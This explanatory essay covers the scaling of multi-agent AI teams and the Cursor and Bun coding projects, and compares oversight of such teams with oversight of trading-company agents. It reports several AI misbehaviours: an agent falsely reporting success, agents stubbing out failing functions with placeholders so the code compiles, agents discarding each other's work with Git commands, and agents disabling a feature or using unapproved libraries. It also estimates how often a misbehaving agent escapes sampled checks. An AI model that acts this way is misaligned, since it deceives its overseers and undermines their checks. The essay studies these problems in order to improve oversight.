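Kim and colleagues decided in advance what each agent's job was in relation to the others. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, varied how much of this the agents could decide themselves. In her coordinator design, one agent assigns roles and the others work in parallel. In the sequential design, agents take turns in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it, then picks its own role or declines to take part. In the shared design, agents know which roles they had in earlier tasks, but all choose at once, without seeing what the others are doing.

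The sequential design performed best. With eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini, it scored 0.72 on a quality scale from 0.25 to 1, compared with 0.64 for the coordinator and 0.50 for the shared design, where agents often duplicated each other's roles. With 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, it scored 0.875, 14 per cent higher than the coordinator's 0.767. With two open models, the gains were about 12 per cent.

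Dochkina takes this as evidence for limited autonomy, but agents in the sequential design both choose their own roles and see finished work, which agents working in parallel cannot see. Another of her tests comes closer to isolating the effect of choosing roles. When agents chose their roles instead of having them fixed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5 per cent higher and the open model GLM-5 scored 9.6 per cent lower. Yet GLM-5 did 12 per cent better in the sequential design than under a coordinator, so seeing finished work probably accounts for more of the advantage than choosing roles does.

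She also tested larger groups and found no significant difference in quality between 64 agents (0.964) and 256 (0.967). Cost rose 4.6 times for 4 times as many agents, which is slightly worse than linear, although her abstract calls the scaling sub-linear. About 45 per cent of the agents in the group of 256 declined to take part.

These were the study's easiest tasks, and teams of 64 agents had already scored close to the maximum. On the hardest tasks, which involved conflicting interests and had no single right answer, teams of 32 and 64 scored only 0.61, so those tasks would be a better test of whether size helps. All the tasks were synthetic, and other language models marked the answers. Dochkina lists both as limitations and plans a check by human judges.

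The sequential design is also slow, because the last of 256 agents cannot begin until the other 255 have finished or declined. It gives up parallel work, which is the main attraction of a large team.

### What a hundred agents buy

More agents may produce a better answer or the same answer sooner. The newsletter Understanding AI describes tests from the system card that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Going from 1 agent to 10 brought the biggest improvement, and further agents added much less. The advantage of the largest team, which had 100 agents, was mostly speed. It was far ahead of teams of 10 and 30 after two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

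Earlier results for a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, also show a modest gain in quality. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web, Anthropic reported scores of 83.7 per cent for the model's best single-agent set-up and 86.6 per cent for a multi-agent one.

In a paper that researchers at Microsoft Research and Berkeley released on 17 September 2026, however, teams scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. On one task, only the team reached the end. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. The newsletter leaves open whether this holds beyond a few examples, but the results suggest that an agent working alone can get stuck in ways that more time does not fix.

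Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, uses a formula from economics to describe the trade between speed and cost. If N agents work at once, their combined output is proportional to

N^λ,

where the exponent λ shows how well the work divides. At λ = 1, doubling the number of agents doubles the output. At lower values they increasingly get in each other's way, and economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter. A job that takes one agent T hours takes N agents T/N^λ hours, and the total number of agent-hours rises to T × N^(1 − λ).

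Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and notes that this is close to economists' estimates for human teams. The next table shows what those values imply.

| Agents | Equivalent in agents that never get in each other's way, λ = 0.5 | The same, λ = 0.7 | Cost of a job compared with one agent, λ = 0.5 | The same, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5 | 3.2 times | 2 times |
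| 100 | 10 | 25 | 10 times | 4 times |
| 1,000 | 32 | 126 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 10,000 | 100 | 631 | 100 times | 16 times |

If one agent needs 1,000 hours for a job, 100 agents would finish it in 100 hours at λ = 0.5, using 10,000 agent-hours in total. At λ = 0.7, they would need about 40 hours and about 4,000 agent-hours. Whether the extra agent-hours are worthwhile depends on how much the principal values an early answer.

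The formula does not fit every experimental result. N^λ always rises with N, but some of the teams Kim and colleagues tested did worse than a single agent, and accuracy in the Flag Game fell beyond 16 agents. The formula best suits jobs that the agents would eventually finish, where the only question is how long they would take. The exponent may also change as training improves. Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's public discussion of this work, said that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. Many results in the controlled studies come from older models, so they may understate what newer teams can do.

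### The run with 10,000 agents

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in a few days. Mathematicians or a proof-checking program must check such a proof before it can be accepted as correct. Even a correct proof would not show that the work needed so many agents, and Understanding AI reports that Brown had no evidence that it did. He thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tried because such runs are so expensive. He gave teamwork less than 10 per cent of the credit and the strength of the model most of it.

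Ord's range gives a rough idea of how much the other 9,000 agents may have sped up the work, if it applies to a different model and a much larger team. Ten times as many agents would do 3 to 5 times the work in the same period. If 10,000 agents took three days, 1,000 would have taken about 9 to 15 days and used a third to a half as much computing.

On a smaller scale, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens teams of agents used to build web applications. The number of tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members, then rose. But the team that uses the fewest tokens per agent may not build the best application. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests a more useful test for a principal, which is to compare two designs that differ by one agent and ask whether the extra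 agent adds enough to justify the resources it uses.

### Limits on performance and limits on oversight

The studies that varied the number of agents ran into different obstacles, so their best sizes are not estimates of one quantity.

| Source | Largest team | Where gains faded | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 9 | About 7 for one model, fewer for a stronger one | Messages use up a fixed token budget |
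| Pavlova and Tanaka | 128 | 16 | Camps form around conflicting evidence |
| Dochkina | 256 | 64 or below | Scores were already near the maximum |
| Anthropic's tests, in Understanding AI | 100 | About 10, given enough time | Smaller teams catch up |
| OpenAI's run, in Understanding AI | 10,000 | Unknown | Cost prevented a comparison |

A principal could remove some of these obstacles with a larger budget or a different way of sharing evidence. None of them shows how many agents a principal can oversee. The researchers mostly scored finished work, often against answers they already had. A user who sends agents to find something out has no such answers to check against. A high score also does not show whether the agents used only permitted means.

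As a team grows, the work of overseeing it grows faster than its useful output. By Ord's estimates, a team 100 times as large does only 10 to 25 times as much useful work, but the principal has 100 times as much to check. The 400 inspections that covered 2 per cent of the work of 100 agents would cover only 0.02 per cent of the work of 10,000. An agent that misbehaves in 100 of its 200 actions would then escape random checks 98 per cent of the time, instead of 13 per cent.

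Pavlova and Tanaka measured something close to control. They gave one-eighth of the agents a fragment that clearly identified the flag and watched how far the correction spread. It raised accuracy by an average of 40 percentage points in groups of 8 and by about 17 in groups of 128. A principal who corrects a few members of a large group should therefore not count on them to correct the rest, even if the proportion corrected is the same as in a small group. This form of control loss appears even without layers of management.

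The limit on oversight matters less when a program can check the work, as with a proof, although the program doesn't check what else the agents did with their tools. For a table of YouTube creators, a principal may run out of capacity to check the work well before the team reaches a hundred agents, even if the hundredth would still add something useful.

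## Coding agents that build large programs together

Software companies run some of the largest groups of AI agents, partly because other programs can check much of their work. In January 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, had about 2,000 agents working at once on a web browser. In May, one engineer supervised up to 64 agents while they translated half a million lines of code into another programming language. Neither Cursor nor the engineer could read all of the agents' work, so both relied heavily on automatic checks.

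### Tests and version control

A software test runs part of a program and compares the result with the right answer. Someone has to write the test, but rerunning it takes very little effort, and it works the same way whichever agent wrote the code. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, adds another check by rejecting code that breaks the language's rules. A principal who runs every test after every change checks all the behaviour the tests cover, instead of a 2 per cent sample.

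Version control makes mistakes in code reversible. A system such as Git stores each set of changes as a commit, and can restore the code as it stood before any commit. A principal who finds a bad commit a week later can still remove it, though other agents may have built on it by then. Git can only restore committed work, and it can't undo what a program did outside the repository.

### Anthropic's research system of 2025

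Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that most coding was a poor fit for groups of agents. Its own multi-agent research system only looked things up, with a lead agent sending out other agents to search in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the searchers, the system scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal test. It did well on questions that were easy to split into parts, such as naming the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500.

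The comparison did not give the group and the single agent equal budgets, whereas Kim and colleagues later did. The group used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a single agent used about 4 times as many. Anthropic thought such systems worked mainly because they used enough tokens on the problem.

Two agents editing the same program can damage each other's work, unlike agents that only read web pages. Anthropic added that coding tasks had fewer parts that agents could work on in parallel, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. Even the search agents needed rules. Early versions created 50 subagents for simple queries, so Anthropic's engineers told the lead agent to use one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison and more than ten for complex research.

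Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that training would soon replace such handwritten rules. That has partly happened at OpenAI. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, now has dynamic workflows, in which the model itself writes the procedure for handing out work. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes Google's version, in which named agents split a task and coordinate on a message board, and a verifier checks their work. In the coding projects of 2026, people still worked out many of the roles and rules by trial and error.

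### Cursor's equal agents

Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, began the browser project in November 2025 with a single agent. According to Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, the agent lost track of what it was doing and often reported success when it was far from finished. Most of the figures below also come from Lin's posts, so they are Cursor's own.

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin explains that his first group of agents had no leader. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, an agent had to lock the file before changing it. But agents kept the lock too long or failed while holding it, and twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three. In Ord's formula, that is an exponent of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, well below his estimate for a newer model.

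Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's edit only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still picked small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts of the browser. Lin attributes this caution to the lack of hierarchy, since no agent was responsible for the whole project.

### Planners, workers and the browser

Cursor next had one agent plan the work and another, the executor, get workers to carry out the plan. After each round, a judge decided whether to run another. Every round had to wait for the slowest worker, and the plan could not change until the next round. Cursor tried merging the planner with the executor and dropping the judge, but this left one agent to plan, research, assign tasks, review code and combine the results. That agent started doing the workers' jobs itself, and sometimes it stopped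 working.

In the design Cursor kept, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can pass part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide its part again. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and has no contact with other workers. When it finishes, it adds its changes to the shared code, and its planner receives a report that includes any concerns and departures from the task.

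For a time, Cursor had an integrator agent check and merge all the changes. Hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Cursor removed it and let the workers settle conflicts themselves.

The agents ran for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Lin said in an interview (Willison 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*) that about 2,000 agents ran at the peak, with around 300 on each machine. He could stop a run but not steer it. The system made 10 million tool calls, which would take one person about 80 working years to read at a minute each.

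The agents could check their work against the compiler, the official web standards and reference images of how pages should look. Cursor had tried requiring every commit to work, but a single typo could halt the whole system while many agents abandoned their tasks to fix it. After Cursor dropped the requirement, other agents usually repaired an error within a few commits. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and stable, but gives no figure.

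The result was a proof of concept that could load GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN. Willison found them usable but a little slow. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, did not work because an agent had switched it off while others were still building support for it. Agents had also used outside code for components that Cursor wanted them to write from scratch.

Lin blames the outside code on his instructions, which did not specify which libraries were allowed. The instructions also left implicit that the browser should be reasonably fast, and agents balanced speed against other goals only after Cursor explicitly asked them to and enforced time limits. This was not control loss, because the principal had never stated that part of the intent.

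### Rebuilding SQLite

In July 2026, Cursor tried an improved version on SQLite, a widely used database program. Lin writes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that Cursor gave the agents SQLite's 835-page manual and told them to build the whole program in the language Rust. The agents had no internet access and no copy of SQLite or its tests. Cursor then graded their database on millions of queries with known answers, from a test suite the agents did not know existed.

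Planners still assigned the work, but Cursor changed how agents dealt with conflicts. In January, Lin had written that workers could handle conflicts themselves. By July, he had found that they did this badly, tending to either overwrite the other agent's change or give up their own. In the new version, a separate agent merges conflicting changes. Unlike the old integrator, it does not delay the other agents' work.

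Planners also had to ensure that no two parts of the group decided the same design question, and agents recorded decisions in shared documents. If a file grew too large, workers could flag it, and the system blocked further changes until another agent had split it up. A worker could change core code outside its task if it left a comment explaining why. Code that depended on the old version then failed to compile, which led the agents working on it to the comment.

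Cursor ran the old and new versions with the same models and the same time budget. After four hours, the new version answered between 73 and 85 per cent of the queries correctly, depending on the models. The old version answered between 11 and 77 per cent correctly. Every run of the new version later reached 100 per cent.

With Grok 4.5, the old version produced 68,000 commits and more than 70,000 conflicts before Cursor paused it after less than two hours. The new version had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. Cursor does not say how many agents took part, but 1,173 of them changed the same file in the old run.

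These results don't show which change helped. Lin suspects that review agents contributed a lot, but he reports no run without them. Some reviewers saw a worker's full transcript and others saw only the code. Cursor also tried reviewers that ran on different models. It left out a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model went into runaway spirals and there was no time to adjust its instructions.

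The cost depended on which models were used. A run with GPT-5.5 in every role cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. A run with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. Lin found the quality similar. But in Kim and colleagues' web-search tests, weak subagents did worse even under a strong orchestrator. Perhaps the compiler and the reviewers caught the cheaper workers' mistakes, while nothing alerted a web searcher to a page it had missed.

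### The port of Bun

Jarred Sumner's project started with a working program and a large set of tests. He created Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust to prevent common memory errors. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines in 11 days. The work used about 50 dynamic workflows and about $165,000 worth of computing at list prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and Sumner works there, so this too is a company's account of its own product.

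For each task, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner tried this on three files before starting on all 1,448.

The agents all shared a folder, and about two minutes into the full run they were disrupting each other. One ran a Git command that sets aside uncommitted changes, and another ran one that discards them. Sumner banned such commands. He didn't have the disk space to give every agent its own copy of the code, so he used four copies, with 16 agents working in each.

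Later, when Sumner asked the agents to make everything compile, they replaced some failing functions with empty placeholders. Many of the workarounds came with long explanatory comments. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the agents stopped doing this within a few hours.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and looked for problems. When he found one, he had Claude change the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand. He ran at most four workflows at a time, so he was mostly overseeing four processes rather than 64 separate agents, which may be why one person could manage it.

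The tests made more than a million checks on each of three operating systems. They were written in a different language from Bun, so they worked on the new version unchanged. Sumner confirmed that the agents had not switched off any tests, then merged the code once it passed them all. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside it.

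| Project | Who assigned the work | What a worker could change | How conflicts were settled | How the result was tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's equal agents | Each agent chose its own task | The task it had claimed | Locks, then rejection of outdated changes | No separate test reported |
| Cursor's browser | Planners and subplanners | Its own copy, then the shared code | Workers resolved them | Compiler, web standards and reference images |
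| Cursor's SQLite | Planners and subplanners | Its task, and core code if it explained why | A separate agent merged the changes | Hidden suite of millions of queries |
| Bun | Workflows that Sumner supervised | Files in one of four copies of the code | A ban on disruptive Git commands | Bun's existing tests |

### What the tests missed

The Rust version of Bun passed every test but did not behave exactly like the original. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that the port broke), all of which his team has since fixed. In one case, the agents had put a necessary step inside a check that Rust keeps in the debugging version but removes from the version sent to users, so the step was missing from the release. In another, an agent had left a temporary value in place, which reduced the number of long filenames that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects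 exceeded.

Nineteen regressions is a small number for a program of this size, and Sumner counts 128 older bugs fixed in the new version. But the regressions show why he kept checking after the tests passed. His team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and set up programs that feed Bun unusual inputs day and night.

Cursor's test suite did not measure how compact a program was. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, the old and new versions both reached 100 per cent, but one had written 64,305 lines of engine code and the other 9,908, a difference that would matter a great deal to anyone who later had to repair the program. The suite also checked only whether queries returned the right answers, so a database could pass even if it was slow or lost data in a power cut. Cursor's staff checked the code after each run for cheating and shortcuts, but Lin says they had done no deeper manual analysis of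 the one codebase they published.

### Human review at a company that doubled its output

Most software companies also have developers review each other's changes, submitted in sets called pull requests, before they join the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this practice at one company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI. The developers used AI coding tools rather than one large group of agents, but by April 2026 the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI.

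Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. AI may not account for the whole increase, since developers chose when to adopt it and how much to use it. In the more cautious of their main models, He and colleagues associate AI use with about 1.5 times the output.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but its number of reviewers only 1.5 times. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share where a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21. Over the same period, automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Applying the human shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture:

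| Human review | For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | For the 310 that replaced them by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more code than before, but about nine times as many pull requests went through without human review. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers have a fairly fixed capacity for careful reading.

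The company saw no sudden fall in quality. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch. Or those faults may seldom have led to a reversal, perhaps because they made code harder to maintain without breaking it. The data don't show which explanation is right, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss outages and maintenance problems. The company was also an unusually favourable case, because it had many new projects and didn't limit spending on AI tools.

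Human review is even rarer among open-source developers who run many agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and put the share of pull requests with a human review below 30 per cent for operators of agent fleets, compared with about 80 per cent for pull requests with no sign of AI. Agents don't explain the whole gap, because the same operators' review rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such tools were in use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) similarly found that most open-source pull requests written by people and AI together closed without explicit review.

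Many developers now use AI to get through the reviews that remain. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of respondents used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and a quarter used it to decide which changes within a pull request deserved attention. Choosing changes this way can direct a reviewer's time better than random sampling if the AI recognises which changes are risky. If the AI overlooks a risky change, the reviewer may never read it.

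## Overseas trading companies: choosing agents who could not be watched

The directors of a seventeenth-century overseas trading company had much less evidence to judge their employees by than Cursor, which could run the browser its agents built to see whether it worked. They sent employees across an ocean with valuable goods, and a poor year's returns could mean either that trade had been bad or that the employees had been stealing. Because the directors could rarely inspect what happened abroad, they relied heavily on choosing whom to send and on what that person stood to lose.

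### The Hudson's Bay Company

The Hudson's Bay Company, given a royal charter in 1670, bought furs, mostly beaver, from Indigenous people in what is now northern Canada. A committee in London ran the company, and its managers lived at trading posts, called factories, on the shore of the bay. Ice closed the bay for most of the year, so ships normally came once each summer. A manager who began stealing just after the ship left had nearly a year before the next ship came, and his replacement might not arrive until the summer after that.

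The main temptation was private trade. A manager could buy furs on his own account, or trade the company's goods and record fewer furs than he had received. Carlos and Nicholas (1990) argued in *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* that the company understood the problem and dealt with it through employment contracts, control systems and a social structure that suited its aims. They disagreed with historians who had argued that long delays left such companies unable to control their managers.

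The company came to recruit many of its men in Orkney, a group of islands north of Scotland. Wars with France gave it another reason to do so, because press gangs were taking men in London for the navy and the northern sea route was safer than the Channel. Carlos and Nicholas suggest that hiring Orkney men may also have eased tensions in small, crowded posts. A Mr Walsh, who ran the New Severn factory in 1690, earned £50 a year. The company also sent its managers claret, hock and sherry.

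Employees swore an oath of fidelity. *Covenant Servants*, a history of the company's labour contracts, quotes the oath taken by the men at York factory on Christmas Eve 1718. They promised to defend the company "to the Utmost Perrill of my Life" and to have no dealings with native people except on a superior's orders. The company also used bonds, sums of money that an employee would forfeit for misconduct.

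Accounts made theft harder to hide. The company set a standard of trade, a price list in beaver skins, so the committee in London knew roughly how many skins a shipment of goods ought to bring. Managers often drove harder bargains than the standard, and the factory accounts recorded the surplus, called the overplus. Suppose the committee sends goods worth 10,000 skins at the standard, and the manager gets 12,000 for them. If he reports 9,000, the committee can demand an explanation in its next letter, but if he reports 10,000 and keeps the other 2,000, the accounts look normal.

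A Hudson's Bay Company employee who stole 2,000 skins still had to get them to a buyer. The company searched for furs that its employees tried to bring home, and because so few ships left the bay each year, a search could catch a theft that the accounts had missed.

Carlos and Nicholas (1993), in *Managing the Manager*, later modelled the company's position and fitted the model to the company's records. Their estimates indicate that the company did have its managers under control. But successful private trade leaves little trace in such records, so the estimates depend a good deal on the model.

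Erikson and Bearman (2006) take a less favourable view in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*. They write that oaths and bonds failed at the Hudson's Bay Company, as they had at the East India Company, and cite other historians who found persistent opportunism at both. Both views could be right if oaths and bonds did little by themselves and the Hudson's Bay Company got its results from pay, accounts and searches.

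### How future pay buys honesty

Walsh's £50 gave him a reason to be honest only if he could not easily earn as much elsewhere. Suppose he could have earned £30 in England. The other £20 is a premium, which he loses if the company dismisses him. Suppose also that a payment keeps only 80 per cent of its value to him with each year's delay, because he is impatient or may not live to collect it. (Erikson and Bearman put mortality in the East India Company at 15 to 20 per cent per sailing season, so the risk of death alone could justify a discount of that size.)

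If he steals this year and loses his job before next year's pay, he gives up future premiums worth

20 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.8² + 20 × 0.8³ + … = 20 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 80.

A single theft worth less than £80 therefore does not pay, even though the premium is only £20 a year.

This assumes that the company always finds out. If the chance of that is only 50%, the expected loss falls to £40, and any theft worth more than that is profitable.

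| Chance that the company finds out | Thefts below this do not pay, with a premium of £20 | Premium needed to deter a theft of £80 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | £80 | £20 |
| 50% | £40 | £40 |
| 25% | £20 | £80 |
| 10% | £8 | £200 |

The figures are the same for a manager who steals that amount every year until the company catches him, provided the chance of detection does not change. A company could also save on pay by checking better, since raising the chance of detection from 10 to 50 per cent cuts the necessary premium from £200 to £40.

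Slow news weakens the threat further. If detection is certain but a replacement takes an extra year to arrive, the thief collects one more premium and loses £64 instead of £80. The threat is weakest near the end of a career. A manager with one more year to serve has £16 to lose, and one about to leave has nothing to lose.

A bond helps with those last years. If the company holds £100 of the manager's money and has an even chance of discovering a theft, the bond adds £50 to his expected loss from stealing, even on his last day. But he must have £100, or relatives who will risk it for him, and he has to trust the company to give it back.

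### The Maghribi traders

Dismissal is also a much weaker threat if somebody else will hire the thief. Suppose that after one year he finds another employer who pays the same premium. He loses only one year's premium, worth £16 to him now. Deterring a theft of £80 would take a premium of £100 a year, five times the premium needed if nobody would hire him.

*Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (Greif, 1989) argues that the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean, solved this problem by sharing news about their agents. The traders had roots in the Muslim lands west of Egypt. A merchant in Fustat, or Old Cairo, could avoid a voyage by sending goods to another trader in Palermo to sell there. But the agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

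Greif called their arrangement a coalition. Its members hired only one another as agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a fellow member. If a known cheat later did business as a merchant, the group did not consider an agent who cheated him to be a cheat.

Greif explains why merchants would refuse to hire a capable agent who had cheated someone else. An agent whom nobody else will hire has less future income to protect, so a merchant would have to pay him more than an agent with a clean record to keep him honest. Each merchant therefore has a selfish reason to join the boycott, as long as he expects the others to do so. This explanation does not require loyalty or a belief that cheats have worse characters. The argument is weaker if agents are hard to replace, because a merchant may then prefer to keep one who has cheated him.

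Most of the evidence comes from the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom where a synagogue in Fustat kept discarded papers. In one letter, Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money, complains that his correspondent is ashamed to receive his letters. In another, a Tunisian agent, Yahya ben Musa, writes that after a merchant in Fustat accused him of keeping the proceeds of a sale, people became hostile and those who owed him money withheld it.

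A third trader, Khalluf ben Musa, sold another man's pepper in Palermo and later got a better price for his own. He shared the gain, although the law did not require it. Greif thinks he wanted to protect his reputation.

### The dispute over the evidence

In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) argued that no such coalition had existed. The traders registered partnerships in court, had courts certify their accounts, and brought debt cases before Muslim as well as Jewish judges. Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. The traders also worked with outsiders, including Muslim agents and partners. Edwards and Ogilvie reasoned that partnerships with outsiders should have been impossible if only the fear of exclusion from the group kept agents honest.

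They also doubted that news travelled well enough. Two brothers in Algeria once wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Traders also often disputed what others wrote about them. If a cheat could return to the group by compensating his victim, as Greif had said, a dishonest merchant had a reason to accuse an honest agent.

In *The Maghribi traders* (2012), Greif replies that he had always accepted that the traders used courts. His claim was that courts did little to keep a distant agent honest. By his count, the works that Edwards and Ogilvie cite contain four legal disputes over agency in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. His earlier reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), puts legal activity of every kind at less than 1 per cent of the documents' content. About 15 per cent of the letters' content concerns the behaviour of other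 traders.

Greif finds between 6 and 10 Muslim agents and partners, compared with at least 550 Maghribi ones. That is under 2 per cent, and he had never claimed that there were no outsiders. He adds that news of a theft did not have to spread everywhere at once, because a merchant could make enquiries before hiring someone.

The two sides also read individual letters differently. Edwards and Ogilvie took a reference to a "court" to mean that Abun had faced legal charges, but Greif points out that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any hall where people gathered. In Yahya's case, the accuser appealed to the court several times without result, then threatened to tell Jewish communities in the east and west about Yahya's conduct, which suggests that he expected publicity to work better.

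The number of lawsuits is limited evidence. People may seldom sue in a court that works well, because debtors pay to avoid being sued, just as merchants may seldom have to boycott anyone if agents fear a boycott. The surviving papers, which come from one synagogue, may also be a poor sample of the traders' legal business.

In the published version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2011), Edwards and Ogilvie accepted that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts, but they still denied that it was exclusive or had a clear membership. In *Making Reputation Work* (2011), Goldberg considered much of the criticism of Greif valid but his questions still worth pursuing.

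The letters are strong evidence that a trader with a bad name could lose business with people he had never cheated. They are weaker evidence for a closed group that followed an agreed rule. They also show that a bad reputation could harm an innocent trader. Abun cleared himself of the charge but had little success rebuilding his network, according to a passage from Goldberg's earlier work that Greif quotes.

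### The East India Company's captains

The English East India Company, chartered in 1600, had trouble choosing its agents because it leased its ships, and for a long time the shipowners could sell the post of captain. The captains traded in ports six to eight months away from London. The company demanded oaths and bonds, but Edward Barlow, a first mate in 1682, doubted that they worked and wrote "let their own consciences be the judge" of how people had kept their oaths.

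Until about 1680, the company carried goods between Asian ports to earn money for its purchases. It then withdrew from this trade and let officers and seamen use part of the hold to carry their own goods between those ports. The company expected a ship to stay in the East for about six months, but a captain could make more money by missing the season for sailing home and trading from port to port in the meantime. Erikson and Bearman find that most of the captains they identify as private traders stayed for over a year.

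Because of these delays, charges for keeping leased ships late probably consumed up to 36 per cent of a season's profits. The directors complained constantly, and Erikson told Columbia Magazine that by 1620 the company was already dismissing and fining captains it caught trading for themselves. But dismissing a good captain could mean relying on a less experienced one. Captains with fewer than two previous voyages met with disaster, such as shipwreck or capture, on 8 per cent of their voyages, compared with 4 per cent for more experienced captains.

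Captains did not record their private trading in the company's books, so Erikson and Bearman inferred it from the routes. They counted a voyage as private trade if it lasted longer than the average for its season and returned to a port it had already visited, excluding simple trips back and forth between two ports. This definition covered 288 of 1,070 voyages between 1680 and 1764. They checked it against the captains' experience, since a private trader needed to know local officials and customs. Among captains who already knew four or more of the regions on their route, 27 of 41 voyages met the definition, compared with 79 of 303 among those who knew none.

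Erikson and Bearman also mapped the network of ports that the company's ships connected, then removed the private traders' voyages. In the periods beginning in 1712, 1720 and 1728, the network broke into two parts. It held together better when they instead removed the same number of other voyages to the same destinations. Private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to find new ports that later became part of the network. Erikson and Bearman conclude that misconduct helped build the trading system through which the company came to dominate the region.

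Part of this result follows from the definition, because a ship that stays for a year and doubles back will usually connect more ports than one that loads its cargo and goes home. Removing such a ship therefore takes more links out of the network. The analysis measures connections between ports, so it cannot show how much the company gained after paying for the delays.

Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, finds instead that the company enforced its contracts by letting employees trade for themselves and dismissing those who served it badly, while salaries and bonds did little. In the earlier calculation, the right to trade corresponds to the premium. Granting it cost the company little, and a dismissed employee lost both the right and the use of the company resources that made it valuable.

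The Hudson's Bay Company could hardly have used the same reward, because any beaver skin that its managers bought for themselves was one the company wanted. The East India Company had given up the trade between Asian ports, so its captains competed with it much less by trading there, although they still used its ships and wasted its time.

### When disobedience was useful

Captain Henry Kent's career shows both the benefits and the harms of this independence. In 1746, on his way to China, he landed twice at Tamborneo, a port probably on or near Borneo that no other company voyage had visited before. On a later voyage he spent months in Madagascar trading guns, ammunition and alcohol for slaves, among other things, although the company was not officially in the slave trade at the time. He put down a revolt by the people he had bought, missed the sailing season and kept the ship in the East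 for an extra year.

Kent knew things about the eastern seas that nobody in London did, and he stood to profit himself, so he had a reason to look for ports where trade was good. The company could use what he found because ships' logs and journals listed the ports visited. But captains hid their private dealings, so the company could not learn from these records which trades had been profitable.

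The company learned little from other kinds of disobedience. Its merchants ashore embezzled funds, and its crews smuggled goods into England. According to Erikson and Bearman, both reduced profits but barely changed the pattern of trade.

The Dutch East India Company allowed its agents less independence than the English company gave its captains. It ran its Asian trade from a single headquarters in Batavia, now Jakarta, where officials concentrated on trades that were already profitable and failed to pursue direct trade with China. The comparison suggests that strict control can keep a company from using local knowledge, although the two companies differed in many other ways.

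The Hudson's Bay Company's overplus may have been a better way to benefit from local knowledge. Managers departed from the official prices because they knew what local people would pay. An honest manager entered the result in the accounts, so the company in London could see what he had done and decide whether to allow it. When captains lingered in Asia, their directors could not make that decision.

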